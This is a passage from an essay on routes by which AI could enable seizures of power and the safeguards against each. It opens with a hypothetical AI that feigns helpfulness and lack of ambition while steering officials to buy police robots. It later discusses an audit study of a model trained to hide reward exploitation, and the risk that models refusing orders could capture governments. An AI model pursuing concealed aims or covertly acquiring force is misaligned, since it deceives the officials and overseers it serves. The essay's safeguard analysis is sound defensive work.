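An AI at risk from such a crowd would have a reason to get robots built. Persuading a minister to buy them would be much easier than persuading soldiers to fire on their neighbours. The AI's arguments could even be true, since robots might save money, fill gaps in recruitment and be immune to bribery. Officials could approve them for those reasons without knowing that the AI had any other purpose.

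The AI could take control before it was self-sufficient. In Lee's view, the world would need 100 million to a billion good robots to replace human labour, but an AI could police a medium-sized country with far fewer. Every robot officer would replace a person who might have refused an order. The AI would therefore be most vulnerable before the robots arrived, so it would have a reason to seem helpful and unambitious until then.

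A language-only AI wouldn't automatically command robots it bought. If the robots took orders only from a police chief, the AI would still need the chief's cooperation. If they took orders from the AI, it would no longer be language-only, and the people who built and deployed the robots would have given it control of physical force that it couldn't get through words.

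## Which safeguards address which route to power?

Having police robots obey only the police chief would be a safeguard against an AI seizing power, but a ruler could replace the chief with someone more compliant. Someone could remove any safeguard, so who could do so matters as much as what the safeguard would prevent and what drawbacks it has.

| Route | Safeguards | Who could remove them | Main cost |
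|---|---|---|---|
| Mass persuasion | Labels, proof that accounts belong to people, tests of persuasive ability | AI companies, platforms, legislators | Some loss of anonymity |
| Captured advice | A second supplier, audits, written human reasons | Officials who find them a nuisance | Staff time |
| Forged orders | Signed messages, calls back to a known number | Whoever controls the keys | Delay in an emergency |
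| Automated force | AI that puts the law first, divided command, limits on weapons | A head of state with enough support | Slower and perhaps weaker forces |
| Any plot that needs AI labour | Models that refuse to help | The developer, or anyone who can retrain the model | Refusal of some legitimate requests |

Forethought, which proposed many of these safeguards, concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them before attempting a coup. But no one person could easily abolish government oversight or software-enforced terms of service. If the safeguards keep a clear opportunity from arising, a leader may also never consider a coup.

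### Rules on persuasion

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans a narrowly defined kind of manipulative AI. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

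A chatbot that gave voters thirty accurate reasons to support a candidate would be legal under this rule, however many it persuaded. If ten of the reasons were false, a regulator could call the chatbot deceptive, but would still have to show significant harm. The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't restrain an army's systems.

Another article requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. This would stop a chatbot from posing as a campaign volunteer, but in experiments, labelling arguments as AI-generated did little to make them less persuasive. A rule that made chatbots disclose whose side they were on would probably help more.

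Fake crowds need a different remedy. In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose that a trusted issuer, such as a government office, give each person one digital credential. A website could then check that an account belonged to a real person without learning who, and limit each person to one account. In the dam example, faking 120 residents would take 120 real people. Jobs on RentAHuman for manipulating social media typically paid $1, so hiring them would cost about $120, and the scheme would make small fake crowds only slightly harder to buy. It would work better against an operator who wants a million accounts. It would also give the issuer power, because a government could refuse credentials to its opponents.

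Neither remedy would stop a company from secretly biasing its own assistant. OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, and outsiders could partly check this. The assistant in the eight-week stealth experiment raised its cause in about 3.4% of conversations. At that rate, testers would need 87 similar conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the cause raised at least once. They could still miss an instruction that applied only to voters in one district, or mistake a single slanted remark for an accident.

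### How laboratories treat persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its system for testing models for severe dangers, tracked persuasion from December 2023. A model would have reached the highest level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

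OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework did not even list persuasion as a research category, its term for a danger that needs more study. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules.

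Laboratory tests of persuasiveness are a poor guide to how many people a campaign will reach. Investigations can catch campaigns that are already running. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group that used ChatGPT to promote a supposedly Israeli think tank, with misattributed academic work and an index favorable to Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts, though the campaign seems to have reached few people anyway.

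Investigators who look for suspicious customers won't find a chief executive who uses an unreleased model to win over a minister. Testing the model before anyone uses it, including inside the company, would at least let the board and regulators know how persuasive it is.

OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to concern about hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the version that leaves out persuasion.

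In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities its own framework tracks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must assess. OpenAI has signed the code, so it has to assess this risk to satisfy European regulators, even if its own framework doesn't require it.

Anthropic bans some political uses of Claude. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of a sample of 250,000 conversations, or about five, contained requests that broke its election rules. Even one such conversation could produce a script that a campaign sends to a million people. Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026) reports that a revised policy that took effect in November tightened the rules on election targeting.

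### Keeping advice independent

The minister considering a $100 million flood barrier could resist a biased adviser only with a credible plan from another source. A second AI could supply one cheaply. But nearly all the leading agents run on models from three companies, so a ministry that buys agents from two suppliers may get the same model from both.

Audits could look for a secret loyalty directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed. Like a ministry that rents an AI adviser, it could only talk to the model.

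Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. It also wants security strong enough to keep out the AI company's own senior executives, because a clean audit gives little assurance if the chief executive can alter the model afterwards.

Some outside assessors already work inside OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published in November 2026, describes arrangements for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors are there by invitation, however, which OpenAI could withdraw. A law could make audits compulsory, which would help against a plot by the company but less against one by the government that appoints the inspectors.

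Officials also need to keep making some decisions themselves. The official in the earlier example signs 600 road contracts in an eight-hour day, spending 48 seconds on each. The ministry could pick one file in twenty at random and require the official to decide it and write down reasons before seeing the AI's recommendation. At eight minutes each, those 30 files would take four hours. The other 570 would still take 7.6 hours at 48 seconds each, so the ministry would need about 45% more officials.

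If an AI rigged 20 awards a year, there would be a 64% chance that the sample included at least one of them. If officials recognised half of the rigged awards they worked through, the chance of discovery would be 40%. The exercise would also keep officials in practice, so the ministry could still manage if it switched the system off. The exercise fails if officials ask another chatbot to write the reasons.

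### Authenticated orders

Digital signatures could stop most forged orders. An army chief would sign each order with a secret key, a long number stored on a secure device. The key turns the order into a code that anyone can check with a matching public key, but nobody can produce without the secret one. Even a perfect imitation of the chief's voice would not be enough to forge a signed order without the device.

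The commander described earlier starts with a 30% belief that the army chief supports a coup. If plotters without the chief's support could fake a signed announcement only 1% of the time, seeing one would make the commander about 97% sure that the chief supports the coup. The safeguard therefore makes a genuine announcement by a treacherous chief more effective.

Requiring signed messages also makes the signing keys a target. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, Erdoğan reached the public through a journalist's phone. If officers had accepted only signed messages, plotters who seized the signing equipment could have prevented him from sending any message the officers would accept. Armies need a backup that doesn't depend on one machine, such as calling a superior back on a known number and having a second officer confirm the order. Any correction must also go out on a channel that everybody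 can hear.

### Limits on automated force

The robots in Forethought's example obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, but they have no rule for when the two conflict. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. It calls agents that would break the law for the people they serve "AI henchmen" and proposes that the law keep them out of high-stakes government work.

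Requiring robots to follow the law would stop a general from using them to arrest parliament. It would be less useful against a ruler who changes the law first. After the Enabling Act of 1933, a robot that followed German law would have enforced many of Hitler's decrees, and in 1944 it would have refused to help the officers who tried to overthrow him. A robot also has to decide what the law is before a court can rule on it, and the president's lawyers may be the only lawyers it can ask.

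Command of military robots can be divided even if the robots don't understand law. Forethought proposes that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. That limit would have to be low. If a tenth of an army can win by frightening the rest into not resisting, splitting the robots among five generals still leaves each with twice as many as a coup might need. For the split to deter a coup, each general must also expect the other four to intervene. Dividing command may also weaken an army. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes how rulers who organised their forces to prevent coups often made them worse at fighting wars.

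Governments could also limit autonomous weapons by treaty. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said superintelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

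*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Even a detailed agreement might not prevent a coup, because a president who personally ordered 10,000 drones to surround the legislature would satisfy a rule that a human must be involved. To protect against that, the rule would have to require approval from several people, each of whom could refuse.

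### Anthropic and the Department of War

A supplier can refuse on everyone's behalf by limiting what customers may do with its AI. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense. The two had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic's terms banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept this wording, and the company refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March.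 On 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with it.

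On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic maintained that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

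Anthropic kept its limits but lost the customer and, by its own account, billions of dollars of business. That loss may discourage other suppliers from setting similar limits. Buying military AI from several companies, as Forethought advises, protects against one disloyal supplier, but it also makes it easier for a government to replace a supplier that refuses its demands.

The department also had a reasonable argument, since voters don't elect AI companies to decide how an army fights. Limits passed into law by Congress would meet that objection. They would narrow what "any lawful use" allows, and a secretary couldn't negotiate them away with a supplier.

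### Models that refuse

Soldiers and clerks once protected societies by refusing orders, and AI that replaces them could be trained to refuse too. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' values, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed. They say Claude should refuse to help with such seizures, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

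Three tests can help judge whether a bid for power is legitimate. The first is whether people are gaining power by methods widely seen as fair, such as winning elections, or by fraud and coercion. The second is whether courts, voters and the press can still check them. The third is whether they are acting openly. A government that postponed an election for three months after an earthquake, announced the delay publicly and obeyed the courts would probably pass, while a secret plan to postpone the election indefinitely would fail all three.

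Claude must refuse to help with the most severe and flagrant power grabs. This is a *hard constraint*, a rule that no argument should override. In less extreme cases, Claude has to use judgement. If it starts to believe that it should help someone gain outsized power, it should suspect that somebody has manipulated it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on a ranking of instructions. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its other instructions, then those of the business using the model, and then the user's. The spec's red lines rule out using models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes", but don't mention coups by name. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the red lines stayed the same,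 while OpenAI added a section telling models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown.

Copies of one model are more likely than soldiers to all make the same decision about whether to refuse an order. If 100 soldiers each have an independent 5% chance of refusing, at least one almost certainly will, and that soldier may warn others. With 100 copies of a model that has the same 5% chance, there might be a 95% chance that none refuses. But if developers raised the model's chance of refusing to 99%, every copy would become that likely to refuse. Copies also lack some of the reasons soldiers have to obey, such as a family to support or the fear of execution.

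Plotters could get around a reliable refusal by splitting the work among copies of a model. One copy could plan fuel deliveries, another could draft a press release, and a third could list judges' home addresses for a supposed security review. Askell and Carlsmith accept that Claude could contribute to a disaster without knowing it. Their document covers Anthropic's general-access models, and they say some specialised models don't fully fit it. It would be especially important to cover a model built for an army.

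### Who judges what is legitimate?

A company that tells its model to refuse the company's own orders can also rewrite that instruction. An article in Lawfare argues that a real constitution limits a ruler to protect the ruled, which Anthropic's isn't meant to do. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* adds that the document is a tool for training a model and creates no legal liability. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique in the California Law Review, praises the document's seriousness and singles out its encouragement of refusal, but the document is still one that a corporation wrote for its own product.

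Making the rules hard to change would answer this complaint, but it would also preserve their mistakes. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to do so. In the meantime, publishing the rules offers weaker protection. People would notice if Anthropic deleted the passage on power. If it secretly trained Claude to ignore the passage, auditors could check whether the model's behaviour differs from the text.

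A deeper problem is that people disagree about legitimacy when it matters most. When Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election, some people thought it had saved democracy from a covert campaign, and others thought it had cancelled a vote because the wrong candidate was winning. If an official had asked an AI to help carry out the ruling, as might have happened, the AI would have had to weigh the court's authority against the voters' choice. Askell and Carlsmith's tests don't establish which should count for more.

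OpenAI argues that if it trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would become a judge of morality on a very broad scale. A model that only follows the law avoids some of this problem, but would have served Hitler after the Enabling Act. Askell and Carlsmith try to cover that case by asking Claude to consider what checks and balances are for, even where the law no longer requires them, so more depends on the model's judgment.

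An AI that judges whether orders are legitimate could gain power of its own if a state depended on it. If one model did most of a government's work and refused any order it classified as illegitimate, the result could be what Sahoo and Shenk call institutional capture. Whoever had trained the model would have a veto over the government without voters' approval.

Askell and Carlsmith limit this danger by telling Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining a task to more drastic action on its own. They point out that Claude often lacks context, can't always check what people tell it, and that someone may be deceiving it to make it intervene. A refusal also does less harm if someone else can do the work. A minister whose AI declined to draft a decree could still ask a civil servant, who would have to decide whether to write it. If no civil servants still knew how, the AI's refusal would be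 final.
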